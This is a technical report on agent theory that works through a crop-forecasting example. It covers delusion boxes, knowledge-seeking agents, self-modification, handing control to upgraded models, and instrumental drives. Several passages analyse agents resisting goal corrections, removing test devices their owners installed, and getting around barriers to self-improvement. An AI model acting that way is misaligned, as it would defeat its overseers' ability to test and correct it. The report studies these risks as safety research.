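Hibbard responds by changing the utility function's input. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. He compares this to judging that his dogs are reasonably happy while they are out of sight in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs, not his view of them, so a false picture of happy dogs would be no use to him.

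In symbols, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

where q is the learned model, z ranges over the sequences of hidden states the model might have gone through, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of each sequence given the history. The model includes the delusion box. If the agent makes its sensors show something pleasant, it knows that it caused the reading itself and learns nothing about the hidden states from it.

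Hibbard's first example has three on-off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is on if exactly one of the previous r and v was on, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped. The agent sees s and v but never r. After learning these rules in a training period, it earns 1 at each step where its guess matches r and 0 otherwise. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace its readings of s and v with values it chooses.

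If the agent believes that r is on with probability p, its best guess earns the larger of p and 1 − p on average. At p = 0.5 it expects 0.5 whatever it guesses, and it can do better only by moving p towards 0 or 1. According to figures Hibbard gave later, the agent estimates correctly in 99% of steps with a true view and 50% with a permanently false one, so it does not alter its readings.

The rules allow slightly more than 0.99, because r is a copy of the s that the agent saw one step earlier. The 1 per cent error applies when the agent has missed a reading and must work out s from older ones. After three missed readings it would still be right about 98 per cent of the time, and its accuracy would fall towards 50 per cent only as unseen errors built up. Hibbard's conclusion still holds, but this agent loses very little from a short period of delusion.

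In his second example, the agent sees the variable that matters but has to predict its next value. The variable holds its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that keeps its view true is certain of three steps in every four and guesses the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that keeps its view false averages 0.5. Only one reading in four is useful, because once the agent has seen a new value it knows the next three, and it would lose nothing by giving itself a false view until the next random draw.

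Hibbard notes that further observation has no value in a deterministic environment that the agent has already learned accurately, because the agent can work out everything that will happen. Such an agent would not prefer a false view, but it would no longer have a reason to refuse one, so any small incentive could lead it to accept one. Hibbard treats the physical universe as stochastic, so he does not expect this limit to matter much for agents that act in it. It could matter for an agent with a narrow task in a very regular setting.

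Within that limit, designers who want accurate sensing would not need a separate rule against self-deception, since the agent would protect its view to get whatever else it wanted. But the same incentive applies when someone else supplies the false picture. The forecaster that counts the crop loses just as much from a false view of the sky if its owners installed the device to test it. If detecting and removing the device would set back its goals less than leaving it in place, it would have reason to do so unless its utility function also gave weight to what the owners wanted.

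Hibbard also says that model-based utility functions may motivate agents to increase their ability to observe, as well as to preserve it. He gives no example or proof, and suggests that the agent's model would need to include the agent's own implementation. In the storm example, the forecaster rejects the false sky and fells the tree because it expects a higher yield with a clear view, so it would be hard to remove its motive for felling the tree while keeping its motive for rejecting the false sky. The designers could still protect the tree by penalising felling or giving some weight to the neighbour's shade.

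The protection also depends on the agent's utility function referring to the right part of its model. The designers write the function before the agent has learned anything, so they can only give a description, such as "the environment variable that is not observed", that they hope will later match something in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. It could also match the wrong thing. If the forecaster took "the weight of the harvest" to mean the number on the scales, it would again prefer the false 100, and its accurate model of the farm would only help it produce one.

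### Agents that want information for its own sake

In Hibbard's examples, agents observe in order to guess better. The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations as its final goal, so it will do more to get them. When covering the crop yields only 20, for example, clearing the tree doesn't increase a forecaster's expected yield. But it does increase the information the forecaster receives, which is measured in bits, where one bit is what a person learns by seeing how a fair coin landed. The blocked camera provides about 0.10 bits a night about the weather and the clear one about 0.46, regardless of how much covering the crop yields. A forecaster whose utility was the number of bits it learned would therefore fell the tree to gain about 0.36 bits a night, even when this didn't improve the expected harvest.

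In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau presents knowledge-seeking agents as fully autonomous because they need no teacher to give them rewards and aim only to explore their world in the best way. Most learning agents have to divide their time between using what they know and looking for something better. Orseau told MIRI that a knowledge-seeker doesn't face this dilemma, because exploring is already the best use of its knowledge.

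However, the early versions had a serious defect, because they sought observations that were hard to predict, and random noise always is. Although no delusion box could tempt Orseau's 2011 agent, he said that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and that one could well call this self-delusion.

The trouble comes from measuring information by unpredictability. Suppose an agent can watch a screen that it knows shows one of four pictures at random, or open a box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball. The next picture has 2 bits of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an observation is, while the colour of the ball has only 1. An entropy-seeking agent watches the screen, and keeps watching because the next picture is always just as unpredictable.

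Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) writes the expected gain as

Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here ν is a possible environment, w(ν) is the agent's present probability for it, and ξ is the agent's prediction averaged over all the possible environments. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ν's predictions are from that average. Every environment the agent considers gives each picture on the screen a one-in-four chance, so the gain from watching is zero. For the closed box, the "red" and "blue" environments each predict one colour with certainty, while the average gives each colour a probability of one half. Opening the box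 gains 1 bit the first time and nothing after that, so the information-seeking agent opens it only once.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and avoids traps it could not escape. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both this agent and the older design eventually act optimally, each by its own measure, in every deterministic computable environment.

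*AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, compares them on a grid where a tile beside their starting position emits random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally. The test was deliberately adversarial and the grid was tiny, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often an agent would meet such a trap elsewhere.

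Researchers who trained neural networks met the same problem. In curiosity-driven learning, a program earns a bonus for reaching observations that it predicted badly. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues placed a virtual television in a maze and let the program change the channel at random. The program learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly than it did without the television. Later that year Burda and others published a different bonus, called random network distillation. A fixed, randomly initialised network processes what the program currently sees, and the program earns the bonus when it fails to predict that network's output. The current observation fully determines the output, so randomness in what happens next doesn't add to the bonus, which fades as a scene becomes familiar. With this bonus, their program beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game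 in which rewards are rare. The method only partly solves the problem, because the program can still earn the bonus by watching a screen that keeps producing images it has never seen.

An agent that seeks information as a means to an end does not need any of these repairs. Static on a screen is worth nothing to the forecaster, however unpredictable it is, because it cannot change what the forecaster does about the cover.

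### Whether a calculation can replace curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a highly capable AI would probably work in this second way. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a mind that takes no delight in discovery could still investigate things, by estimating what the information is worth and acting on the estimate.

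The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate the value of some discoveries beforehand, as when a person notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason, and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can think of such cases only because they have a sense of which oddities tend to be worth investigating. Another kind of mind could learn the same pattern from past cases and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange noises but digging up discoloured ground only when digging is easy. It would then explore without enjoying it. They consider this the most likely outcome, though not certain, and allow that language models may end up wanting some kinds of information for its own sake.

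The calculation is only as accurate as the beliefs it uses. Suppose the forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance that the tree is causing its poor readings and a 99 per cent chance that a scratch on the lens is. It can't inspect the lens, and felling the tree would reduce its payoff by 5 units. The expected gain from felling it is only 0.01 × 30 × 9.2 = 2.76 units over a season of 30 nights, so the forecaster leaves the tree standing. If the tree is the cause, the forecaster forgoes a net 271 units over the season. It won't discover its mistake, because a scratched lens would produce the same readings. A forecaster that valued experimenting for its own sake would have felled the tree and discovered the cause.

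This can happen to far more capable agents. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), acting on a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment, does not lead to enough exploration, and AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely. Among other remedies, the paper suggests adding an exploration component similar to a knowledge-seeking agent. One such design, BayesExp, normally pursues reward but seeks information for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes this as a way to make the agent's average performance approach the best possible in the long run, which maximising expected reward alone does not guarantee.

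That is a real difficulty for the claim that calculating is the most efficient way to explore, though it does not show that curiosity is better. If the 1 per cent estimate is sound, the curious forecaster wastes its effort on 99 farms out of 100. Extra exploration helps when the agent's beliefs are badly wrong and mistakes do little harm, but the agent can't tell whether it is in that position. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a sensible mind would allow for its own errors and sometimes investigate things without a specific reason, as they expect a superintelligence to do. It would then have deliberately adopted something very like BayesExp's exploration bursts, without any accompanying feeling. Their argument that a mind could do without human delight in discovery therefore still holds. The stronger suggestion, that an accurate estimate of the value of information is enough to guide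 exploration, fails because an agent that has never looked has little to base the estimate on.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI which started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This fits awkwardly with their argument that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would judge the change by the number of cubes it expected to result. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake would refuse to stop wanting them if it expected to make fewer discoveries afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this in a footnote that limits the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that do not prefer to pursue information "in an emotional way". An AI could give up curiosity that was only a habit serving its other goals, but one that valued discovery itself would keep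 investigating after the information had stopped being useful for anything else.

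## An agent offered a better predictive model

Suppose the tree stays, and a supplier offers the forecaster new software for reading the camera's picture. The present software reads the picture through the leaves correctly on 70 per cent of nights, while the new software would read the same picture correctly on 90 per cent, in storms and fine weather alike. If the forecaster's utility is the crop and covering yields 60, the expected yield rises from 74.2 to 83.4. The gain of 9.2 units a night is the same as the gain from felling the tree, because the calculation uses only the accuracy of the reading, whether that comes from a clearer view or better software.

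However, the forecaster may find it much harder to establish the 90 per cent for the software than for the tree. Its present model of the farm already covers leaves and lenses, so it can predict that readings would improve without the leaves. The software would replace part of that model. If the forecaster could work out what the software would conclude from tonight's picture, it would not need the software, so it has to value conclusions that it cannot yet reach.

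### Judging a new model by the old one

A forecaster that evaluated the new software by its own current probabilities would badly misjudge it. Suppose that, on nights with the same weather, the two programs make mistakes independently of each other. They would then disagree on 34 per cent of nights.

| Present software | New software | Share of nights | Chance of a storm, from the present reading alone | Chance of a storm, given both readings |
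|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Storm | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| Storm | Fine | 21% | 50% | 10% |
| Fine | Storm | 13% | 15.5% | 62.3% |
| Fine | Fine | 45% | 15.5% | 2% |

When only the present software warns, following the new software would mean leaving the crop open, which yields 50 instead of 60 by the forecaster's present probabilities. When only the new software warns, following it would mean covering the crop for 60, although an open crop yields 84.5 by the present probabilities. Weighted by frequency, these choices appear to lose 0.21 × 10 + 0.13 × 24.5 = 5.3 units a night. The forecaster would turn down software worth 9.2 because it seemed to lose 5.3. No rival model could pass this test, since the present choices are already the best by the present probabilities.

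*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proves (Proposition 8.1) that an agent without such shortcomings never chooses to modify itself, under the following assumptions. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow from the next step on. It can compute the value of every option exactly, and it interacts with the environment only through its observations and actions. It changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better.

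The proof is by contradiction. If the agent could do strictly better by switching to another policy, that policy would have to do strictly better after at least one possible next observation, because a policy's value is an average over those observations. But after that observation, the agent's own policy picks the best available combination of action and next policy, which is at least as good as whatever the other policy would pick. The other policy therefore cannot do strictly better, and the agent has no reason to switch.

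An ideal agent already draws every conclusion its evidence supports, so new software that only processes the same picture and experience more cleverly is worth nothing to it. The software could still be useful if it contained evidence the agent lacked, such as lessons from a million photographs of other skies, but the agent could take those in as ordinary observations without changing how it reasons. Only a forecaster that falls short of the ideal gains the part of the 9.2 that comes from better processing.

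According to the book, an agent can use its existing model to predict the results of changing its utility function, and the proposition implies that it will refuse the change. It cannot judge a more accurate prediction model in that way, and has to learn one from its past record. Improving the model is therefore "part of the agent definition rather than an action" that the agent chooses. The designers build in a procedure that refits the model as the record grows.

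Ordinary learning may follow a built-in procedure, but a forecaster offered a better model by a supplier has to decide whether to accept it. If all model updating were built in, an agent would never make such a decision, and the last step of the core argument would fail. An agent that could rewrite itself could also remove the built-in procedure. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues note that designers may make an agent explore more than it would choose to, and that an agent which expects to lose utility by this may turn itself into one that doesn't explore. An agent could likewise remove a procedure for refitting its model if it expected the procedure to lose more utility than it gained.

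### Learning from the record what an improvement is worth

Real agents have limited memory and processing time, and more of either would let them predict better. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, points out that such an agent cannot use its limited resources to calculate what it would calculate with more. It has to act before a slow simulation of its improved self could finish.

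His solution is to let the agent learn from its own past what improvements are worth. For each past step i, the agent calculates a score from the utility that followed:

score(i) = [u(i) + γ × u(i+1) + … + γ^(t−i) × u(t)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here u(i) is the utility at step i, t is the present step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The division stops recent steps from scoring low merely because little time has passed since them. The agent records the scores alongside its actions and observations, then searches for the program that best accounts for the whole record, preferring short programs. It uses this program to predict the score each available action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest prediction. If buying memory has tended to raise its scores, it will expect a high score from buying more, without having to assume what form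 its improved self will take.

Hibbard illustrates the idea with chess. In 2013 D. R. Ferreira found an approximate relation between a chess program's search depth (how many moves ahead it looks) and its Elo rating (a summary of its results against other players). A programmer can use this relation to predict how well a deeper-searching version will play before building it, without knowing any of the moves it would choose.

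The forecaster could use its record in the same way. Suppose it has run its present software for one, two and four minutes on different nights, and has been right 62, 66 and 70 per cent of the time. Each doubling has added 4 percentage points, and each point is worth 0.46 units a night, so another doubling should add about 1.84 units. Five more doublings, to 128 minutes, should raise its accuracy to 90 per cent, for a total gain of 9.2 units a night. The forecaster can estimate this without knowing what it would conclude about any particular sky after running that long.

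The price of computing limits how long the forecaster will keep computing. At 0.1 units a minute, going from 16 to 32 minutes costs 1.6 units and is worthwhile, but going from 32 to 64 costs 3.2 and isn't, so the forecaster stops at 32. With a fixed price and diminishing returns, this supports the objection that incentives of this kind are easy to bound. But if computing became ten times cheaper, the same forecaster would continue to 256 minutes.

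An agent may not need to try an improvement itself to expect a benefit from it. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) argues that an agent with a single model of itself and its environment would look for shared explanations of its own improvements and those of others. For example, a farm's forecasting agent that saw harvests rise on a neighbouring farm after a change of software could expect a similar rise on its own farm from the same change.

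Neither paper reports an experiment with such an agent, and the method has a weakness. If the forecaster had spent extra minutes only on skies that were hard to read, its record would show long computations followed by poor harvests, and it might conclude that thinking longer caused them. To avoid this mistake, it would have to account for how difficult each sky was. The record is also of little use for judging a kind of improvement that neither the forecaster nor anyone it has observed has tried.

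If the forecaster can get a trial copy of the supplier's software, a simpler remedy is to test it on 100 stored pictures from nights whose weather the forecaster already knows. If the software reads 90 of them correctly, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 3 percentage points, which is worth about 1.4 units a night, so a gain near 9.2 units would still be clear. The forecaster can see that the software works without understanding how. This makes the last step of the core argument much more plausible than the standard theory alone does, at least for upgrades that an agent can test on problems whose answers it has.

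### Consulting a model and handing over to it

The forecaster can consult the new software, treating its output as one more observation and still making its own decision. Or it can defer to the software and do whatever is best according to the software's probabilities.

Good's theorem applies to consulting the software if its output is free, because the forecaster can always ignore that output. After a handover, the forecaster can no longer ignore it, so the proof fails.

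The difference shows up if the software is overconfident. Suppose it reports a 95 per cent chance of a storm with every warning, although storms follow only 79.4 per cent of its warnings. If covering yields 60, this does no harm, because covering is the right response at either figure. If covering yields only 10, the software still covers after a warning, because at 95 per cent the expected yield of an open crop is 5. The true expected yield is 20.6. A forecaster that hands over expects 0.34 × 10 + 63 = 66.4, which is 3.6 less than the 70 it would expect from never covering. A forecaster that consults the software knows that the 95 per cent figure is too high, so it leaves the crop open and expects 70.

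Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when handing over is justified. They use "expert" for any source of probabilities that an agent might defer to, such as a better-informed person or the opinions the agent itself will hold after some change. To defer to an expert, in their account, is to be willing to give it power of attorney. Let π be the agent's present probabilities, and let S be the strategy of always choosing what the expert's probabilities recommend. The agent defers if, in every decision problem and for every option O in it,

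EU_π(S) ≥ EU_π(O)

They prove that this condition, which they call Value, is equivalent to one about estimates, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, whatever that turns out to be. In words, if the agent learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, its own estimate would be at least t as well. The overconfident software fails this test. On learning that the software put the chance of a storm at 95 per cent or more, the forecaster would put it at 79.4.

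An expert's opinion can be as valuable as perfect information even when giving the expert control is the worst thing an agent could do. In one example, the agent considers two possibilities, a and b, equally likely, and the expert always gives 80 per cent to the false one. A bet on the truth wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. An agent that bets without consulting the expert expects 0, while one that hands the bet to the expert is certain to lose 1. But an agent that can see the expert's opinion before betting will choose the opposite and win 1 every time.

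Checking an expert's probabilities one proposition at a time may not be enough. Dorst and colleagues describe an agent that gives three possible states probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent. The expert passes a weaker test called Trust, which covers every proposition and every conditional probability but not every numerical quantity. One bet pays 29 in the first state but loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert would take this bet under any of its possible opinions, but the agent expects to lose 0.26 on it. A forecaster that tested its software only on yes-or-no questions could make a similar mistake by letting the software decide about amounts.

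Total Trust is also less demanding because an agent can satisfy it towards an expert that doubts its own expertise. An older rule, Reflection, makes this impossible. It requires the agent to adopt exactly the probabilities it learns the expert has, but on learning them the agent becomes certain that they are the expert's, which the expert itself doubts. Under Total Trust, the forecaster doesn't need software that is certain of its own reliability before it can reasonably hand over.

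Even when a handover to new software is justified, the software can be more useful as an adviser. Suppose covering yields 25 and the new software reports its chances accurately. With a handover, the forecaster covers after every new warning and expects 0.34 × 25 + 63 = 71.5. If it keeps both programs, it expects about 73.2, because it can leave the crop open on nights when only the new one warns. An open crop yields 37.7 on average on those nights. Although the old software is much worse, its forecasts still help identify when the new one is more likely to be wrong.

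The forecaster would therefore hand over to the new software only if running and comparing both programs cost more than about 1.7 units a night, or if it had no time to compare them. This may often be true of an agent short of computing power, the kind that benefits most from an upgrade. A handover can also cover more than the agent has tested. Dorst and colleagues observe that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. If the new software replaced the forecaster's whole predictive model, good results on 100 pictures of the sky would be weak grounds for letting it judge soil, prices or the next upgrade.

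### An upgrade that may change the goal

If an agent calculates utility from its predictive model, as Hibbard proposes, changing the model can also affect the agent's goal. The designers intend this, since a better model should identify more accurately what they meant. But a new model might divide the farm differently, and the forecaster might then mistake the figure on the scales for the harvest and start to prefer a false reading of 100.

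Suppose the upgrade has a chance c of corrupting the goal in this way, and that a corrupted forecaster neglects the crop, which then yields 0. The forecaster should accept if

(1 − c) × 83.4 > 74.2

which holds when c is below 1 − 74.2/83.4, or about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent it accepts and expects 79.2. At 20 per cent it would expect only 66.7 and keeps its old software.

The forecaster may also have reason to inspect the upgrade first. At a 5 per cent risk, an inspection certain to reveal any corruption would raise the expected yield from 79.2 to 82.9, a gain of 3.7 for a single night. The inspection is worth most, 8.2, at an 11 per cent risk, when the forecaster is least sure whether to accept. Over a season of 30 nights, the inspection at 5 per cent risk is worth about 111, so a forecaster that looks further ahead will take more trouble to protect its goal.

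All this assumes that the forecaster counts a neglected crop as a loss, even though its corrupted successor wouldn't mind. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent will make that judgement only if it calculates value in a particular way. They define three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function they use to judge the future and in whether they expect a self-modification to change their behaviour. The table lists them, along with how each would respond to a patch that set the forecaster's utility to 100 whatever happened to the crop.

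| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Allows for changed behaviour? | Response to the patch | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | Accepts it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its false utility |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Refuses it | Resists correction |

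The hedonistic forecaster installs the patch because it expects a value of 100 with it and 83.4 without it. The ignorant forecaster uses the right goal but expects to keep tending the crop as before, so it sees no difference between the options and may install the patch arbitrarily. Only the realistic forecaster recognises that the patch would make it satisfied with anything, and that it would then let the crop fail.

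Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that original function, in any situation it actually reaches. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will do and judges them by its current goal. Designers don't have to make the utility function penalise self-modification, which is convenient because some modifications are useful, such as those that save computing time. The result is stronger than Proposition 8.1, which relies on the agent not modifying itself when there is a tie. Here the agent may break ties in any way and will still make only harmless changes.

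However, the theorem keeps the agent's beliefs about the world fixed, so it doesn't directly cover an upgrade to the model that produces them. If the agent's utility function takes its input from that model, the theorem would also need a guarantee that the function still refers to the crop after the upgrade. The 11 per cent calculation is a way to act without that guarantee, but it is only as reliable as the forecaster's estimate of c, which comes from the old model.

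### Small errors and the demand for proof

A realistic agent in the sense of the theorem also has to optimise perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that requirement. Their agent may choose any policy whose expected discounted utility is within a small amount ε of the best. They ask how much of the utility still attainable at step t it might by then have thrown away. With utility between 0 and 1 at each step, the most it can lose is

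min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with t. The second is the most utility any agent could obtain from then on, so the loss cannot exceed it.

The possible loss grows over time because later losses are discounted more. Suppose γ = 0.9, so that the most an agent can obtain is 10, and the agent's tolerance ε is 0.01. A loss at step t is multiplied by 0.9^(t−1) when valued from the start. After 22 steps the agent might be losing 0.1, after 44 about 1, and after 66 the whole 10, because even a total loss that far ahead counts for less than 0.01 at the start. The agent could therefore adopt a successor that works well for 66 steps and does nothing useful afterwards.

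Other kinds of error don't grow. Tětek and colleagues also consider perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. With the same γ, an agent whose probabilities are off by at most 0.01 can lose about 1.65 of the 10 at any time, but the ability to modify itself doesn't increase this loss. The agent keeps doing what is best according to its almost correct beliefs, and it refuses changes that look bad according to them. As in the theorem about realistic agents, the agent can't modify its beliefs.

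These are worst cases for an agent that can make any change to itself at any moment, with nobody to correct it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimiser will decay like this. They also acknowledge that the decay is unimportant to anyone who really discounts the future that heavily. It matters if the designers used discounting to make the calculations manageable but still cared about the later steps.

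An agent could guard against its own errors by changing itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware and initial software, its environment, the rules of probability and its utility function. The machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite has higher utility than leaving the software as it is.

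If the software is left alone, the search continues and may find other rewrites later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. If the axioms are consistent, each change is then the best one available at the time, which Schmidhuber calls global optimality. The utility of switching already takes into account everything the new software will do, including further rewrites, so the same proof covers those later changes too.

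The machine can also address the difficulty of judging a better model in advance, because it only has to prove which option has the higher utility, not calculate either utility exactly. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time needed to install the change, whatever the faster subroutine later finds.

However, the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths, and a real machine will also run out of time or memory. The machine might well be unable to prove that the supplier's software is an improvement, because the software's accuracy depends on how clouds behave and not only on how code runs. The machine can use recorded inputs as premises, so 100 stored pictures could help, but only if its axioms about the environment allow it to reason from past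 skies to future ones. Without such axioms, it forgoes the 9.2. If the axioms allow this reasoning but are false, the machine can prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

A proof of higher expected utility also doesn't rule out a bad result. Even with a known 5 per cent chance of corruption, the machine could prove that the upgrade raises the expected yield from 74.2 to 79.2, and install it. Hibbard expects practical AI systems to depend on statistical learning, and suggests that designers may have to address safety with confidence levels instead of proofs. A forecaster that relied on confidence levels could accept the software after testing it on the stored pictures, but would sometimes accept software that had passed by luck. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design. This report discusses experiments with programs that rewrite themselves alongside the language-model agents.

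### Whether an upgrade that keeps the goal is harmless

An agent that improves its predictions and keeps its goal may still be a cause for concern if that goal differs from what people want. The theorem about realistic agents seems to suggest otherwise, but it measures harm by the agent's initial utility function, which Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume captures what people want.

The neighbour's tree shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the new software would be right 95 per cent of the time with a clear view, felling the tree for a single night's view costs 2.5, and the forecaster values only the crop.

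If covering yields 60, the forecaster would fell the tree with the old software but not with the new. Felling is worth 9.2 with the old software but only 2.3 with the new, where it adds just 5 percentage points of accuracy.

If covering yields 20, the upgrade has the opposite effect. With the old software, felling the tree was worth nothing because neither view could change the decision. The new software still can't change it through the leaves, but with a clear view it is 95 per cent accurate, which is enough for a warning to justify covering. Felling now raises the expected yield by 2.9, from 70 to 72.9, so the agent fells the tree and the neighbour loses the shade.

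In both cases, the forecaster has the same goal before and after the upgrade, and the upgrade never leaves it worse off by its own utility function. The effect on the neighbour depends on the yield of a covered crop, which has nothing to do with the neighbour. To judge whether the upgrade is benign, someone would have to work out what new ways of gaining it gives the forecaster, and whom those would harm.

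The same gap affects how much risk the forecaster accepts. Suppose a corrupted forecaster would also ruin machinery worth 1,000 units to the farm's owner, a loss the forecaster's utility function leaves out. The owner would want the upgrade only if the chance of corruption was below 9.2/1083.4, or about 0.85 per cent, but the forecaster would accept any chance below 11 per cent. If the chance was 5 per cent and an inspection was available for 6 units, the owner would prefer to inspect before deciding. The forecaster would accept the upgrade without inspecting, because the inspection is worth only 3.7 units to it for a single night.

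The owner may notice the problem and offer a patch that makes the forecaster count the neighbour's shade at full weight. A realistic forecaster with the old software, and with covering at 60, judges the patch by its present goal. If felling costs nothing, it expects 83.4 without the patch, because it will fell the tree, and 74.2 with the patch. The patch looks like a loss of 9.2, so the forecaster has as much reason to avoid it as to accept the supplier's software. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, which will resist if the designers specified the utility function wrongly and want to change it. This is a particular problem for imperfect optimisers, because Tětek and colleagues' worst case assumes that nobody outside can correct the agent, and an agent that protects its goal is harder to correct.

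A better predictive model would also help the forecaster foresee the patch and find a way around it. The designers could avoid the conflict by making the forecaster give some weight to the owner's wishes from the start, so that it would count a refusal the owner didn't want as a loss. If they tried to add this later, the forecaster would already have a reason to refuse.

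## Agents whose goals are unknown

In the cases so far, the analyst knew the forecaster's utility function and could work out why it would clear the tree or accept new software. An observer who encounters an unfamiliar agent usually can't do this. But if almost every goal gave an agent reason to gather information and improve its own thinking, the observer could predict both behaviours without knowing the agent's goal.

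### Arguments from usefulness

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this kind of prediction about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which identifies several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to improve themselves. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster, it will play better from then on, and a robot with a different goal would benefit in the same way.

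The argument relies on the agent having a long horizon. Suppose the forecaster's new software, worth 9.2 units a night, costs 100 units. Over a 30-night season, the forecaster gains 176 units by buying it. If the forecaster counts only the next 10 nights, it expects to lose 8 units and keeps its old software.

Omohundro also argues that a system would remove flaws in its own reasoning. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent can lose resources and get nothing in return unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles without ending up better off. Pressure from competitors removes only the flaws they currently exploit, but a system that could examine its own structure would consider every possible flaw and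 have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This condition limits the conclusion, because a flaw that will lose the forecaster 1 unit in total is not worth using 10 units to repair.

Designers might try to prevent self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code. Omohundro expects this to fail, because a capable system would look for a way around the barrier. It could build another program to do the improved computation, or add a new layer of software above the code it can't change. However, it has reason to do so only if the improvement is worth more than the effort and risk involved. A barrier may therefore stop only agents that have little to gain from improving themselves.

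The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an observer can't infer an agent's goal from its intelligence. But some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and he concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He expects such predictions to be more accurate for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice what would help them.

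Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He thinks cognitive enhancement would be very valuable in the special case of an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. Other agents may want less of it. A note in *The Superintelligent Will* gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

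A modest goal does not by itself stop an agent from seeking information. In another of Bostrom's notes, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue for as long as it had nothing better to do. It would eventually stop if each check had even a small drawback. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent chance of having failed, each check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth of what it was, and the drawback of each check is a millionth of the value of success. The agent will stop after four checks, because it would gain slightly less from a fifth than it would lose.

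### When one signal is better for every goal

These arguments rest on what is usually useful. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell gives the exact condition under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every goal.

Let A(r | s) be the probability that signal A gives reading r when the state of the world is s. Signal B is A with noise added if there is a fixed table of probabilities N for which

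B(r′ | s) = Σ N(r′ | r) × A(r | s)

for every state s and every reading r′ of B, where the sum runs over the readings of A. The table N must not depend on s, so whoever adds the noise can look at A's reading but not at the world. Blackwell's theorem says that A is at least as valuable as B to every expected-utility maximiser, in every decision about s, exactly when B is A with noise added.

One direction follows from the reasoning behind Good's theorem. An agent that has A can add the noise that turns A into B and then act as it would have acted on B, so having A can't make it worse off. For the other direction, if no noise can turn A into B, then B allows some pattern of actions across states that A does not. The patterns that A allows form a convex region, so a flat surface separates the extra pattern from that region. The slope of that surface gives a utility function for which B is worth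 more than A.

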